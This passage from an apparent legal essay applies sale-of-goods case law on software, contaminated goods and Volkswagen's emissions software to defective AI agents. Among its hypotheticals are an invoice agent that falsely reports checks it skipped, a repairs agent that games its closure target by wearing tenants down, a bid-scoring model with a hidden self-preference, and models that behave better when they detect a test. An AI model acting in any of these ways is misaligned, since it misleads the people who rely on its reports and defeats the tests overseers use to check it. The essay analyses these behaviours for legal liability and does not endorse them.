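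The contract did promise satisfactory quality, and Southwark argued that this covered fitness for the council's purposes. Charles Russell Speechlys' *Software Was Fit For Purpose* (2011) explains why the judge disagreed. The statute makes fitness an aspect of quality only "in appropriate cases", so he looked at the rest of the contract, where the council had acknowledged that the software had not been prepared to meet its individual requirements. In any event, the statutory test of quality concerns the general or common purposes of such goods. Akenhead thought Arcindex passed that test because, with cleaned-up data, it could have removed a vast amount of duplicated information.

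The council also could not rely on the terms implied by the sale statute. In the part of the judgment that legalguide.ie reproduces, Akenhead held that the £67,000 deal for Arcindex was a licence, not a sale. The licence was "perpetual", but Orchard kept title to the software and could demand the copies back if the licence ended. Akenhead added, obiter, that software on a disc could in principle be goods.

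He also refused to imply a common-law term that the software would be reasonably suitable, because it would have contradicted the written terms. This is a serious problem for businesses that depend on that implied term when they use hosted AI, because a supplier can weaken it with a sentence stating that the product is standard and not made for the customer's needs, even before a court considers any exclusion clause.

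In a later ruling on legal costs in *London Borough of Southwark v IBM UK Limited*, Akenhead (2011) explained that the council lost mainly because it never proved it had asked for anything Arcindex could not do. It called none of the six people who might have testified about the period before the contract. It had also removed the software from its servers before IBM's expert could inspect it, but Akenhead gave the removal little weight because the experts only had to compare what Arcindex could do with what the council had required.

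The buyer of an AI agent could not safely delete its evidence in the same way. Anyone could read Arcindex's manual to learn what the software did. The main evidence of an agent's occasional false reports is in the logs from the version the buyer used, and the supplier may have withdrawn that version long before a trial.

### Kingsway Hall followed a recommendation

The Kingsway Hall, a 170-bed, four-star hotel in Covent Garden, bought a booking system called Entirety from Red Sky in October 2006. Red Sky had said it would stop supporting the hotel's existing software and had recommended Entirety as a replacement. Entirety was a standard package that many other hotels used. Construction Management gives the price as £49,999 plus £7,528 a year.

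Problems began almost immediately. The system showed the wrong number of available rooms, produced inaccurate reports of no-shows, and left mini-bar charges unallocated. The servers often froze, and the main one crashed. Entirety also could not handle group bookings, which mattered a great deal to a busy central London hotel. By mid-January 2007 the hotel had to employ an extra reservations agent to make up for these faults. It gave Red Sky until 31 March to correct them, and rejected the system in April.

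Red Sky's defence was much like IBM's. The company argued that the hotel had bought an off-the-shelf package after ample opportunity to investigate it, had never stated a specific purpose, and had failed to train its staff. Judge Toulmin found that the system had "fundamental problems" that a lack of training could not explain. Red Sky's employees knew that group bookings were essential. The company's demonstrations, according to The Caterer's *London hotel wins compensation after IT failure*, "did not show the potential problems or limitations". The hotel had relied on Red Sky's advice, so the Entirety software had to be fit for the hotel's purpose, and it was not. Out-Law's *Software company's liability clause was not 'reasonable', says High Court* reports an award of £110,997.54 for lost profits and goodwill, the cost of the software, and extra staff.

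Toulmin described the purpose in unusually broad terms. In the extract from his judgment published by SCL, he found that Entirety was meant to "increase revenue and occupancy levels", speed up check-in and check-out, and handle group bookings accurately. Higher revenue is a business result, not a function of the software. AI suppliers often sell agents on similar results, such as lower costs or faster service, so their customers could cite this passage. But Entirety also failed at basic functions such as counting free rooms, so the judgment gives only modest support to a buyer whose system performs every function correctly without bringing any business benefit.

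Toulmin applied the statutes on goods to Entirety, whereas Akenhead held that Southwark had not bought goods. The facts that helped the hotel would still be relevant to a hosted agent governed by the common-law term, because they show what both parties intended the software to do.

### From a stated purpose to a broken promise

The Court of Appeal set out the steps of a claim under section 14(3) in *BSS Group v Makers* (2011), summarised in Humphreys' *Sale of goods*. Plumbing contractors working on a pub were using Uponor-brand plastic pipes and fittings supplied by a specialist dealer. They asked the dealer for more parts for the same project. The dealer sent valves that were incompatible with a Uponor adaptor, a connection came loose under pressure, and the pub flooded.

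The court first asked whether the buyer had made its purpose known, expressly or by implication. It had, because the dealer knew about the project and could easily infer that the valves had to work with the Uponor parts. The court then asked whether the valves were reasonably fit for that purpose, and they were not. Finally, it asked whether the dealer had shown that the contractors did not rely on the dealer's skill and judgment, or that it was unreasonable for them to do so. The seller bears the burden of proof on this last point. The dealer could not meet it and had to pay for the flood.

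Kingsway Hall passes each of these steps. Red Sky knew about the group bookings, Entirety could not handle them, and Red Sky could hardly deny that the hotel relied on its recommendation. Southwark would have failed at the first step, because the only requirements it could prove were ones that Arcindex met. It would also have had trouble with reliance, because its own staff had assessed the product and decided they wanted it.

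A buyer may rely on the seller for some matters and on itself for others. In *Jewson v Boyhan* (2003), the boiler case mentioned earlier, Kelly, a developer, told a merchant he wanted boilers for flats he intended to sell, but gave it no information about the building. The boilers were sound but gave the flats low energy ratings and made them harder to sell. As CMS's *What employers want* explains, the Court of Appeal held that Kelly had not relied on the merchant to judge how the boilers would affect the ratings of those particular flats.

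Buyers of AI are likely to divide their reliance in the same way. A firm may rely on its own staff to decide whether an invoice agent suits its accounts, and on the supplier to ensure that the agent makes the checks it reports. If the firm compares six agents and chooses one without advice, the supplier can argue that the firm, like Southwark, made up its own mind. That argument is persuasive for limitations that a trial would reveal, such as an inability to read handwriting. It is much weaker for rare false reports, which a short trial would probably miss and which the firm cannot predict because it has no access to the agent's training.

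### Unusual ships, sensitive skin and unusual users

A buyer can explain its purpose, rely on the seller, and still lose because of something neither of them knew. That happened in *Slater v Finning*, the case of the fishing vessel and its three failed camshafts, where the owners claimed about £662,500 and recovered nothing. *James Slater and Hamish Slater (A Firm) and Others v Finning Ltd* (Keith, Griffiths and colleagues, 1996) describes the evidence that the camshafts were not at fault. The same model had worked in hundreds of similar engines, and the vessel's old engine later ran for many thousands of miles in another boat, apparently without a new camshaft. The trial judge concluded that something outside the engine was causing destructive vibration.

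In *Slater*, the House of Lords relied heavily on *Griffiths v Peter Conway* (1939). A woman ordered a Harris tweed coat, which gave her dermatitis because she had abnormally sensitive skin. Neither she nor the seller had known about her condition. Sir Wilfrid Greene, the senior judge in the Court of Appeal, reasoned that she had never disclosed the relevant purpose, which was to clothe someone with such skin. Hedley calls this sophistry, since the seller knew who would be wearing the coat. But Lord Steyn thought that a ruling for the buyers in *Slater* would let "caveat venditor" (let the seller beware) "run riot".

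For AI used in unusual conditions, the type of evidence in *Slater* may matter more than the rule. A supplier that provides one model to hundreds of customers can compare their results. If an agent fails only at one warehouse where staff write reports in a private shorthand, the supplier can blame the shorthand. If it reports false checks at about the same rate for every customer, the comparison helps the buyer, provided the buyer can obtain it.

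Hedley noted that *Slater* leaves one situation unclear, where neither the buyer's needs nor the seller's goods are peculiar but the two are incompatible. AI produces many failures of this kind. An agent trained mostly on American invoices may read 4/5 as 5 April when a British buyer means 4 May. Both formats are ordinary. A court would probably consider what a competent supplier should have anticipated because, as Hedley notes, a buyer pays partly for the supplier's knowledge of the more usual peculiarities. On that basis, the British buyer should win.

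The same reasoning limits how far *Griffiths* can protect the maker of a chatbot used by vulnerable people, as some chatbot makers have found in lawsuits. Hedley worried that sellers of food or medicine might argue that their products need not be suitable for pregnant women. Pregnancy is common, and so are youth, illness and distress among the users of a popular chatbot. A supplier could still rely on *Griffiths* if the harmful reaction was rare and neither side could have expected it. That would be harder if the user had told the chatbot about the condition.

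### The buyer's duty to cooperate

Buyers who know about their own peculiarities are expected to mention them. In *Anglo Group v Winther Browne*, described by Cohen (2000) in *IT law*, a supplier of decorative items to DIY stores chose a standard business system called Charisma without outside advice and decided against additional custom software. The seller, BML, warned that the company's pricing and discount structures did not suit the system and advised it to change them. The company later complained that some operations took too long and that correcting a single entry could mean retyping everything. It stopped paying for the system in 1997.

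Toulmin, who later decided *Kingsway Hall*, held that buyers and suppliers of standard systems must cooperate. The buyer has to explain its needs clearly and make a reasonable effort to learn the system. The supplier has to say whether and how it can meet those needs, mention any alternatives if it cannot, and take reasonable steps to see that the buyer gets training. They must then work together on any problems. He rejected some of the company's complaints as unproved or trivial, and attributed others to its refusal to change its working practices or accept BML's help. One bug produced incorrect stock figures, but the company had not proved any loss from it.

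A firm that buys an invoice agent therefore ought to describe its invoices accurately and learn to write clear instructions. It is harder to argue that cooperation includes checking every report by hand, since that would defeat the point of buying the agent. Toulmin awarded Kingsway Hall more than £38,000 for staff time spent coping with Entirety. By analogy, a firm that must hire a clerk to repeat the agent's checks could claim the clerk's wages. But the stock figures in *Anglo Group* suggest that the other false reports may be harder to claim for. If the invoice was genuine and the firm paid the right supplier, it may have no loss to prove beyond the agent's lower value.

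### The purpose of a general-purpose model

Entirety was made for hotels and Charisma for running a business, but a general-purpose AI model is supplied for many different tasks, such as drafting letters, writing code, summarising documents and operating other software. The statute refers to fitness for "all the purposes" for which such goods are commonly supplied. Read literally, this would make a model defective if it were very bad at any common task. A court would probably be less strict, since a reasonable person does not expect a cheap model to be equally good at everything.

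The buyer of such a model will find it difficult to establish a particular purpose under section 14(3). In the pheasant case, Lord Reid explained that buyers must disclose their purpose so that the seller can use its skill to choose suitable goods. A purpose is too broad if different qualities of goods would serve it. For example, a customer who asks for cloth to make overcoats has not told the dealer what quality to supply. A company that buys a model "to help our staff" has told its supplier even less about what it needs.

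But some requirements are common to nearly every task. A model that reports work it has not done is less useful for coding, research and bookkeeping, just as poor brakes make a car worse on any journey. The buyer can therefore argue that false reporting makes the model unsatisfactory in general, without proving a particular purpose. None of the judges in these cases had to consider this argument, but it fits the distinction that Estates Gazette reports from *Jewson* between goods that are unsatisfactory in themselves and goods that don't suit one buyer's circumstances.

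Customers usually describe their tasks most precisely in their prompts, which they write after the contract. A case about water pipes suggests that this is too late to define the purpose a system must be fit for. In *J Murphy & Sons v Johnston Precast* (2008, published by The National Archives), a contractor ordered plastic pipe reinforced with glass fibre for a water main in west London. The contractor later filled the tunnel around the pipe with foam concrete, and in 2004 the pipe burst near Shepherd's Bush. The contractor argued that the pipe should have been fit for "a foam concrete environment". The judge refused to imply that term because nobody had mentioned foam concrete to the supplier before the contract. He also doubted whether the conditions around a pipe could be part of its purpose, which was to carry drinking water.

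So a prompt written in June cannot ordinarily establish the purpose of a contract made in January. The same rule applies to British consumers, because the fitness term in their contracts covers purposes they made known before the contract was made. A prompt may still help show what an earlier, more general description meant. A customer who pays monthly can also argue that each renewal is a new contract and that the supplier already knew from June's prompts what July's subscription was for.

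The supplier would reply that no employee reads the prompt. Lord Reid's explanation suggests that this is not always decisive. Some services analyse each prompt to choose which of several models will answer it. A supplier that does this has automated the choice of suitable goods, and it has an opportunity to take the customer's purpose into account.

The judge in *Murphy* did find a more limited duty that continued after the contract. Unlike the promise of fitness, this duty depended on the supplier's knowledge. The supplier had to warn the contractor if it knew, or ought reasonably to have known, that foam concrete might damage its pipe, but the judge found nothing that should have alarmed it. A company that hosts a model often learns far more about how customers use its product than a pipe maker does. If the company's tests show that the model invents checks when it does bookkeeping, a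 similar duty could require the company to warn customers who use the model for that work.

Marketing can help establish a buyer's purpose before the contract. Section 14(3) requires the buyer to make the purpose known, but *BSS* shows that a court may readily infer it. If a supplier advertises an agent for checking invoices and a firm buys it in response, the firm's purpose is obvious. An advertisement that lists forty possible uses is less helpful because it does not show which one the buyer has in mind.

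Some AI developers also publish statements of how they intend their models to behave, including that the models should not deceive users. Such a statement describes the product, much as the Arcindex manual did. Southwark lost partly because the software matched the manual, and by the same logic a model that departs from its published description may be defective. Developers often phrase these documents as aims rather than promises, which weakens the buyer's case. The documents can also help the supplier, because a buyer will struggle to present a refusal as a defect if the developer has stated that the model will refuse such requests.

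### Meeting the measure but missing its purpose

A written target can create a different problem. Suppose a housing association buys an AI agent to handle 2,000 repair requests a month, so that tenants get repairs sooner. Under the contract, the agent must close 95% of requests within 48 hours, and a request counts as closed if the tenant has not replied to the agent's last message for 24 hours. The agent closes 97% on time. But it has learned that tenants often give up when it asks for more photographs, so it keeps asking for photographs it doesn't need. Of the 1,940 requests it closes on time, 400 are for leaks and broken boilers that nobody has repaired.

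AI researchers call this specification gaming. The agent runs well, makes no false reports and exceeds its target, but defeats the target's purpose.

The result would depend heavily on who proposed the target. If the association's experts wrote it, tested several agents and chose this one, the case looks like *Southwark*. If the association said it wanted faster repairs, and the supplier then proposed both the target and the agent, the case is closer to *Kingsway Hall*, because the target would be the supplier's own method of serving a purpose it knew about.

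The supplier's best reply is that the parties wrote down a number to avoid this kind of argument, and that it based its price on that number. "A good repair service" could mean almost anything, and Akenhead would not imply a promise of suitability that contradicted the agreed terms. The association knew its tenants and could have required a completed repair before a request counted as closed. The supplier could also cite Kelly's boilers, which were sound in themselves but unhelpful for the flats he wanted to sell.

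This reply is convincing if the association counted the wrong thing. If the agent had answered every tenant promptly and sensibly, the association could hardly blame it for slow repairs. The reply is less convincing when the agent causes the problem by discouraging tenants. A driver who buys an ordinary car can't complain that it gets stuck in mud, but could complain if it achieved its advertised fuel economy by switching off the headlights at night, even without having specified that they should stay on.

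Toulmin's description of the purpose in *Kingsway Hall* included a similar condition. Entirety had to make check-in quicker "while preserving the accuracy of the system", so checking guests quickly into occupied rooms would not have been enough. The housing association would argue that its target came with an equally obvious condition, that the agent should not close requests by wearing tenants down.

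The supplier might still answer that the association entered the 95% target as the agent's only goal, so the buyer's instructions were at fault, not the product. But a specialist supplier is more likely than a housing association to know that agents can pursue a target in unwanted ways. Under *Anglo Group*, the supplier should have explained how its product could meet the association's needs, which would include warning that the target was unsafe to use alone.

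## Britvic v Messer and goods that work but carry a hidden harm

Southwark and the Kingsway Hall argued with their suppliers about what the software could do. In Britvic v Messer, nobody disputed that the carbon dioxide Messer sold to Britvic carbonated the drinks as it should. The problem was that the gas also contained benzene.

Terra Nitrogen made the carbon dioxide at its Severnside plant near Bristol and sold it to Messer, which sold it on to Britvic, the brewer Bass and other drinks makers. In May 1998 the companies learned that the carbon dioxide contained traces of benzene, which can cause cancer in large enough amounts. According to the Court of Appeal in *Messer UK Ltd. & Anor. v Britvic Soft Drinks Ltd. & Ors* (2002), natural gas containing benzene had leaked past the part of the plant that normally removed it.

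The amounts of benzene were tiny. *Recovering the Costs of Product Recalls* (Mondaq, 2001), an article from the law firm that acted for Terra's insurers, reports that Britvic's tests found up to 20 parts per billion in its drinks. The agriculture ministry noted that a person would have to drink 40 litres of mineral water with that much benzene to take in as much as they would from breathing city air for a day. But the drinks makers remembered Perrier, whose share of the British mineral water market fell from 60% before a benzene scare in 1990 to 9% about a decade later, though growing competition also contributed. Britvic and Bass recalled stock and sued Messer for the cost.

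Mr Justice Tomlinson held that the gas was neither of satisfactory quality nor reasonably fit for its purpose. His reasons, extracted in *Britvic Soft Drinks Ltd v Messer UK Ltd*, mostly concern consumers. They would not want a drink accidentally contaminated with a measurable amount of a known carcinogen, even if it could not hurt them. No consumer would knowingly buy the affected drinks, and a responsible company could not be seen trying to sell them. In his view, an ingredient that had this effect on the finished product was not satisfactory, however well it otherwise worked.

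Britvic recovered £2,077,195 and Bass £80,500. Messer abandoned its appeal against those awards, and its barrister accepted that the traces were medically negligible but commercially "dynamite". The reasoning on quality therefore comes from a trial judge, and the appeal judges assumed it was right.

An AI system can have a similar fault. Suppose a council buys an agent to score the bids for its contracts. The agent reads the bids accurately and finishes on time, but its training has left it with a slight preference for bids that the same model helped to write. The preference is worth about half a point out of 100. In the council's first 40 contests the winner leads by at least three points, so the preference changes no result. But once the bidders hear of it, the losers will dispute every score and the council can hardly go on using the agent. On Tomlinson's reasoning the agent is unsatisfactory,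 because the council needed scores that bidders would accept, much as Britvic needed gas for drinks that people would buy.

Messer also pointed to the relevant technical standard, British Standard 4105, which set limits for the impurities people expected to find in carbon dioxide, such as oil and sulphur compounds. It had no test for benzene or strychnine because nobody thought either would be there. At trial, Tomlinson had read the standard's description of the gas as suitable for food as a separate promise, but Lord Justice Mance held on appeal that the standard contained no promise about benzene. Messer was still liable because the implied terms covered what the standard left out.

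Developers publish their models' scores on benchmarks, standard tests that likewise cover only the faults somebody thought of. By analogy, an agent could pass every published safety test and still be unsatisfactory because of a fault that none of them covers. Mr Justice Neuberger added that where the standard did set a limit for an impurity, a buyer could not complain about amounts below it. A contract that stated how much bias the council would tolerate should protect the agent's seller in the same way.

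### Poisons that nobody was looking for

Benzene was a familiar poison, but *Henry Kendall & Sons (A Firm) v William Lillico & Sons Ltd* (1968), the House of Lords case about poisoned pheasants, involved one the feed trade had never heard of. Importers had only begun bringing in Brazilian groundnuts in 1959. When very large numbers of young turkeys died in the summer of 1960, the deaths looked like an epidemic of an unknown disease until investigators traced them to the feed. The Brazilian nuts contained up to five parts per million of aflatoxin, a mould poison, and Indian groundnuts, which Britain had imported for years, also contained some.

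Lord Reid used the knowledge of the time to judge what a reasonable examination would reveal. A latent defect can therefore be a poison unknown to science, or a well-known one, like benzene, that nobody had reason to test for. It could also be a tendency in a model that no available test would reveal.

The House of Lords case *Hill (Christopher) Ltd v Ashington Piggeries Ltd* (1971) concerned mink feed. Udall, an expert mink farmer, designed a food called King Size and asked Christopher Hill, a feed company, to make it. Hill made 167 kinds of animal feed but had no experience of mink. It supplied King Size to about 100 farms from May 1960, with no real trouble until July 1961, when mink began to die of a previously unknown liver disease.

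The buyers first blamed an antioxidant but dropped that theory several days into the trial. The cause proved to be Norwegian herring meal. The producer had preserved the herring with sodium nitrite, and a chemical reaction had created a poison, DMNA. The damage came from 8½ tons of a 333½-ton delivery, and no animal that ate the rest was known to have been injured.

Hill argued that mink were Udall's business and that Udall, having written the recipe, had relied on his own judgment about what they could safely eat. The Court of Appeal agreed, but the House of Lords did not. *Recent Developments in the Law* (Dawkins, 1972) explains that Udall had set the formula but Hill had selected the ingredients, and Hill's herring meal made the food unfit. Udall had relied on Hill only in part, but the fault lay in that part. The case summary *Christopher Hill Ltd v Ashington Piggeries Ltd* quotes one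 of the judges describing the principle of partial reliance as settled law since well before 1934.

Many businesses buy AI in roughly the way Udall bought mink food. The customer writes the instructions and supplies the data, and the developer supplies the model. If the council had told its agent to favour local firms, that bias would have been part of the council's own recipe. But the agent's preference for the model's own prose came from the model, which was the developer's ingredient. The council had no say in the model's training and no way to inspect it.

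A buyer's expertise does not necessarily change this. Kendall sold the groundnuts to Grimsdale, a member of the same trade association, and was still liable to Grimsdale because the groundnuts were unfit.

### Why ignorance is no defence

*Seller's Liability for Defective Goods*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, traces the strict rule to an 1877 decision. The court held that a seller's liability did not depend on whether reasonable care or skill could have discovered the defect. If the rule applies to the sale of a model, the buyer need only show that the unwanted tendency was present at supply and made the model unsatisfactory or unfit. The developer is then liable even if it ran every known test.

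The rule can be just as hard on a company that only resells. Messer had made none of the gas, but Mance thought it should still be responsible, since the buyers had no reason to test for benzene and Messer could expect to pass the loss back to Terra. In other claims, Bacardi sought £2.125 million in recall costs from Thomas Hardy Packaging, which claimed against Messer, which claimed against Terra, according to CMS's *When it's a Bacardi Breezer*. A company that builds a bid-scoring product on somebody else's model would want a contract that lets it pass such losses back to the model's developer.

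In negligence the buyer has to show carelessness, so it matters what the supplier could have foreseen. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), Lord Macmillan quoted an older test that requires a supplier to take ordinary care where "everyone of ordinary sense would, if he thought, recognise at once" the danger of not doing so. Nobody in the feed trade would have recognised the danger of aflatoxin in early 1960, so a claim that Kendall had been careless would almost certainly have failed.

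*Grant v Australian Knitting Mills*, a Privy Council case of the 1930s, applied both rules to the same woollen underwear. Grant developed dermatitis because the garments contained irritating sulphites. According to CaseMine's summary, the shop was liable under the sale statute even though no reasonable examination would have revealed the chemical. The manufacturer, which had no contract with Grant, was liable for negligence in making the garments.

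The gap between the two rules is narrower for AI than it was for groundnuts. Developers know that training can leave a model with unintended tendencies, and publish research about this, so the general danger is foreseeable even when the particular tendency is not. But a developer can defend a negligence claim by showing that it took reasonable precautions. If no available test would have found the agent's preference, the developer was not careless in failing to run one, although it may still have been careless to recommend the agent for public contracts without a warning. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 also excuses a producer if scientific knowledge at the time would not have allowed it to discover the defect, but the sale statute contains no such defence.

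Some judges have disliked how far this goes. Manyam, in *Sale of Goods Contracts and the Requirement of Fitness for Purpose*, quotes Lord Diplock's dissent in the mink case. Diplock thought the law had moved far enough from "buyer beware" to "seller beware" and would have stopped it there, but he accepted the majority's view as a choice of policy. Manyam thinks the statute has already fixed the balance, leaving judges little room to adjust it for a sympathetic defendant.

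Most AI suppliers have a better answer, because gas, groundnuts and herring meal are all goods, whereas a business that uses a hosted agent probably depends on Glidewell's common-law term. That term requires a program to be reasonably capable of achieving its intended purpose. It includes no separate promise of satisfactory quality, and Messer's gas was capable of carbonating a drink. The buyer would therefore have to argue that avoiding the hidden harm was part of the program's intended purpose.

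*Hazlewood Grocery Ltd v Lion Foods Ltd* (2007), a High Court dispute over chilli powder, suggests how goods that work can still be unfit for their purpose. Both sides accepted that the powder was for making food "in all respects suitable to be sold on to the general public". Similarly, if the council and its supplier had agreed that the agent was for producing scores that bidders could trust, a hidden preference would defeat that purpose even if the agent ranked every bid correctly.

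### Measuring a tendency

A laboratory can measure how much benzene is in a bottle, but researchers mostly infer a model's preference from its behaviour. They might give the agent two versions of the same bid, one written by a person and one reworded by the model, and compare the scores over several hundred runs. The supplier could reply that the difference is due to chance, or that the reworded bids really were clearer.

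Judges have accepted evidence of this kind before. In *Cammell Laird v Manganese Bronze* (1934), a company made ship's propellers to order and got them right only at the third attempt. Hedley notes that nobody could explain the fault, but the court was sure that it lay in the propeller and not in the rest of the ship. In *Slater v Finning*, the trial judge used similar reasoning to find that the camshafts were not at fault, because hundreds of others had worked well elsewhere. A buyer of AI would want a similar comparison, in which different models score the same bids.

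The buyer also does not have to explain how the flaw got in. Lion sold Hazlewood about 1,000 kg of chilli powder containing 120 to 240 parts per billion of Para Red, an industrial dye that posed no risk to health at that level. Lion's supplier suggested that 12 kg of chilli from Uzbekistan had got into the batch, but that would have accounted for only 7.2 parts per billion. Judge Behrens concluded that the source remained a mystery, and Lion still owed the agreed damages of £562,500.

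Lion also argued that the powder passed the usual test, which could not detect less than 500 parts per billion of Para Red. A more sensitive method could detect 10 parts per billion, and at least five laboratories offered it by March 2005. The contract required powder "free from foreign and extraneous matter", and Behrens read "free from" as absolute. He thought Lion was confusing what the words meant with how a laboratory would check them. Lion later rewrote its specification to allow up to 20 parts per billion of Para Red. A supplier that promises an AI agent "free from bias" takes the same risk, because later tests may reveal bias that current ones miss.

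The comparison with benzene is weaker for removing the flaw. Terra's plant normally kept benzene out, and the drinks makers could have bought gas from two other suppliers. A developer can retrain a model to remove one preference, but may not know whether the preference is gone or the model only behaves well when tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did.

### When every model has the flaw

If nobody can make a model free of hidden flaws, a supplier will say that no reasonable buyer expects one. Lord Reid's speech in *Kendall* supports that argument. He reasoned that where several qualities of goods commonly sell under one description, the lowest quality is merchantable. By the time of the trial, the country's largest feed maker was testing Indian groundnuts only after buying them. It destroyed the worst and put the rest into cattle feed. Other buyers who found poison in the nuts asked for a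 discount, never got one, and did not press the point. To Reid this showed that the trade regarded contaminated nuts as merchantable. An AI supplier could offer similar evidence if customers learn about a model's odd preferences and keep paying full price.

A remark of Mance's would also help the supplier. When he rejected Messer's attempt to exclude the implied terms, he distinguished an earlier case about software, whose supply he called "an exercise notoriously liable to give rise to problems". He was discussing whether the exclusion was reasonable, not what counts as satisfactory quality, but if buyers expect problems with software, that expectation also affects what a reasonable person would find satisfactory.

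The *Britvic* facts suggest a limit to the argument. City air already exposed people to far more benzene than the drinks did, but this did not help Messer, because people did not expect benzene in a soft drink. A council might likewise tolerate a model's stylistic quirks in a press release but reject them in a contract award.

The sellers in *Kendall* were still liable on fitness even though the trade tolerated the goods, because goods that were safe in cattle feed, at no more than 5% of the mixture, were not therefore safe for poultry. So a flaw that every model shares weakens a claim about general quality much more than one about a stated purpose. If no existing model can score bids impartially, a seller that recommends one for scoring bids has promised something it cannot supply.

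### A tendency that never shows itself

The benzene was physically present in the bottles, but the agent's preference changed no result in 40 contests, so the supplier could fairly ask what was wrong with 40 correct results. Mance's judgment partly answers this. He imagined carbon dioxide that was physically the same as any other but unsuitable for food because the public believed that one of its ingredients came from sweated labour. If a reputation can make an ingredient unfit, a bias that has not yet changed an outcome can make an agent unfit, at least where the buyer has to answer to other people for the results.

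However, the chilli case showed that public opinion is an unsteady measure of quality. On 3 May 2005 the Food Standards Agency advised manufacturers to recall everything made with Lion's powder, and Hazlewood lost nearly 104,000 cases of food. Sixteen days later, after the industry lobbied it, the agency stopped asking manufacturers to withdraw food with so little dye. Hazlewood then released products made from a different batch of Lion's powder that it knew contained 80 parts per billion of dye.

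Behrens judged the powder as things stood at the date of sale, when the agency tolerated no dye and a recall was predictable. He did not discuss *Kendall*, where Reid had allowed reassuring discoveries made after the sale to count in the sellers' favour. The two approaches could produce different results if a scare about an AI model faded within a month. *Kendall* is the higher authority, but the issue there was whether goods were commercially saleable under the old wording. Under the present test, the *Hazlewood* approach seems the better guide for AI because it depends on whether the reaction was predictable and reasonable when the buyer had to deal with it.

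If someone discovers a hidden flaw before it does any damage, the buyer's loss is mainly the cost of responding. Britvic recovered the cost of recalling and destroying its stock. This included drinks that turned out to be below the recall limit, because putting them back on sale might have caused a worse scare. It recovered none of the £6 million or more that it claimed in lost profits, because it could not show that the publicity had reduced demand. The council could similarly claim the cost of having people rescore its 40 contests, but would struggle to recover anything for a general loss of confidence among bidders. A private firm that uses the same agent to rank its suppliers confidentially has a weaker case, because outsiders may never object. It would have to argue that the risk of a wrong result was itself the defect, as the patient did with a pacemaker in *Medtel v Courtney*.

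## The Volkswagen emissions software and conduct that changes under test

The fault in Volkswagen's diesel cars was harder to catch than the benzene in Messer's gas, which was present whether or not anyone tested the gas. Software in the cars detected the official emissions test and made the engine run more cleanly until the test ended. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test, so the diesel cases help show whether a product that passed its test can still be defective.

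### How the software worked

A diesel engine produces nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that damage the lungs, when it burns fuel at high temperatures. Exhaust gas recirculation reduces them by sending some of the exhaust back into the engine, which lowers the temperature. But it also creates more soot, which can clog parts of the system.

Before selling a car model in the European Union, a manufacturer needs type approval, an official certificate that the model meets the technical rules. For emissions, a laboratory ran the car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds called the New European Driving Cycle. A fixed sequence is easy for software to recognise. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which exposed the scheme in September 2015, the clues used by the software in Volkswagen's American cars included speed, steering wheel position, air pressure and how long the engine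 had been running.

In Europe, the software ran the recirculation system in two modes, as *Porsche Inter Auto and Volkswagen* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022) describes. One mode ran only during the approval test and recirculated more of the exhaust than the other, which ran on the road. The car drove normally, so its owner had no reason to suspect anything.

### Why official approval did not save the car

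In December 2013 a consumer in Austria, DS, bought a Volkswagen with this software from Porsche Inter Auto, an independent dealer. The KBA, Germany's motor vehicle authority, had approved the model without knowing about the two modes, and would have refused if it had known. In October 2015 it ordered Volkswagen to remove them. In February 2017 DS had new software installed. This used the cleaner setting on the road as well, but recirculation worked fully only at outside temperatures between 15 and 33°C. DS sued to get the price back and lost in two Austrian courts. The Austrian Supreme Court then put three questions to the EU Court of Justice.

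The car still had a valid approval and DS could lawfully drive it, so one question was whether it could nonetheless fail to conform to the contract. The consumer sales directive then in force required goods to have the quality and performance normal for their type and which a consumer could reasonably expect. The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that an authority may approve a model only if it meets the emissions rules, which include a ban on defeat devices, and that the manufacturer must supply a certificate of conformity with each car. A buyer can therefore expect the car to comply with those rules even if the contract does not mention them.

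The approval did not change this. The legislation allowed for an illegal device being discovered after an authority had approved the model, and the authority could then withdraw its approval. The Court thought this was apparently such a case, since nobody had told the KBA about the two modes.

Another question was whether the defect was minor, since a consumer could not cancel a sale over a minor lack of conformity and DS would have bought the car even knowing about the software. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Software in diesel vehicles which reduces the effectiveness of the emission control* (2022) reports its ruling that a prohibited defeat device is not a minor defect even in that case. This fits the Court's objective approach to conformity, which is based on what consumers in general can expect of an approved car, not on whether one buyer would have minded.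 The ruling did not guarantee DS a refund, because a consumer normally had to seek repair or replacement first, and the Austrian courts still had to decide the case.

Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, had already reached a similar view on more practical grounds. In an order of 8 January 2019 (*VIII ZR 225/17*), the court stated that a car with a prohibited defeat device was unfit for ordinary use because the authorities might ban it from the road. Although the car ran well on the day of the sale, its owner could not be sure of being able to keep driving it.

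The order gave the judges' provisional view before a hearing that never took place. *Abschaltsoftware in Dieselfahrzeugen ist ein Sachmangel*, from the German legal publisher IWW, reports that the parties settled, so no judgment followed. The buyer had wanted the dealer to replace the car with one of the same type without the software. Two lower courts had rejected the claim because Volkswagen no longer made that version, but the Bundesgerichtshof doubted that reasoning.

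### Illegality, dishonesty and a misleading warning

Volkswagen's device was deliberate, secret and illegal, but the courts gave these facts very different weight. The EU Court relied on the breach of the emissions rules and mentioned the secrecy only to explain how a car with an illegal device came to have a valid approval. The German court relied on the risk of a driving ban. Neither court required the buyer to prove that the seller, or even Volkswagen, had been dishonest. An independent dealer could therefore have sold a defective car while knowing as little about the software as Messer knew about the benzene.

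This partly helps the buyer of an AI model, who does not need to show that the developer meant the model to behave better under test. That claim would be hard to prove and usually untrue. But unless a law forbids the difference in behaviour, the buyer cannot rely on the presence of an illegal device, and must show that the difference makes the model worse than a reasonable buyer would expect.

An earlier German case about a clutch suggests how a buyer might do this. In the Bundesgerichtshof's *VIII ZR 66/17* (2018), a car's software displayed a warning that the clutch was overheating and that the driver should stop to let it cool, although it could also cool while the driver carried on. The court held that the misleading warning made the car defective, and that the seller could not cure the defect by telling the buyer to ignore the warning. The decision did not depend on an illegal device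 or on anyone's dishonesty.

The invoice agent that claims to have done checks it skipped has more in common with this car than with the Volkswagen. Both do their main job but give the user false information about what they are doing or what they need. By analogy, a supplier could not cure the agent's fault by telling customers not to believe its reports, especially if they bought the agent partly for those reports.

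### The English judgment leaves quality undecided

Volkswagen settled an English group action over its cars for £193 million in 2022, before any judge had decided whether they were of satisfactory quality. A much larger action against other manufacturers, involving about 1.6 million claimants, reached its first main judgment on 10 July 2026. Lady Justice Cockerill heard evidence about 20 sample vehicles from five manufacturers and rejected most of the allegations.

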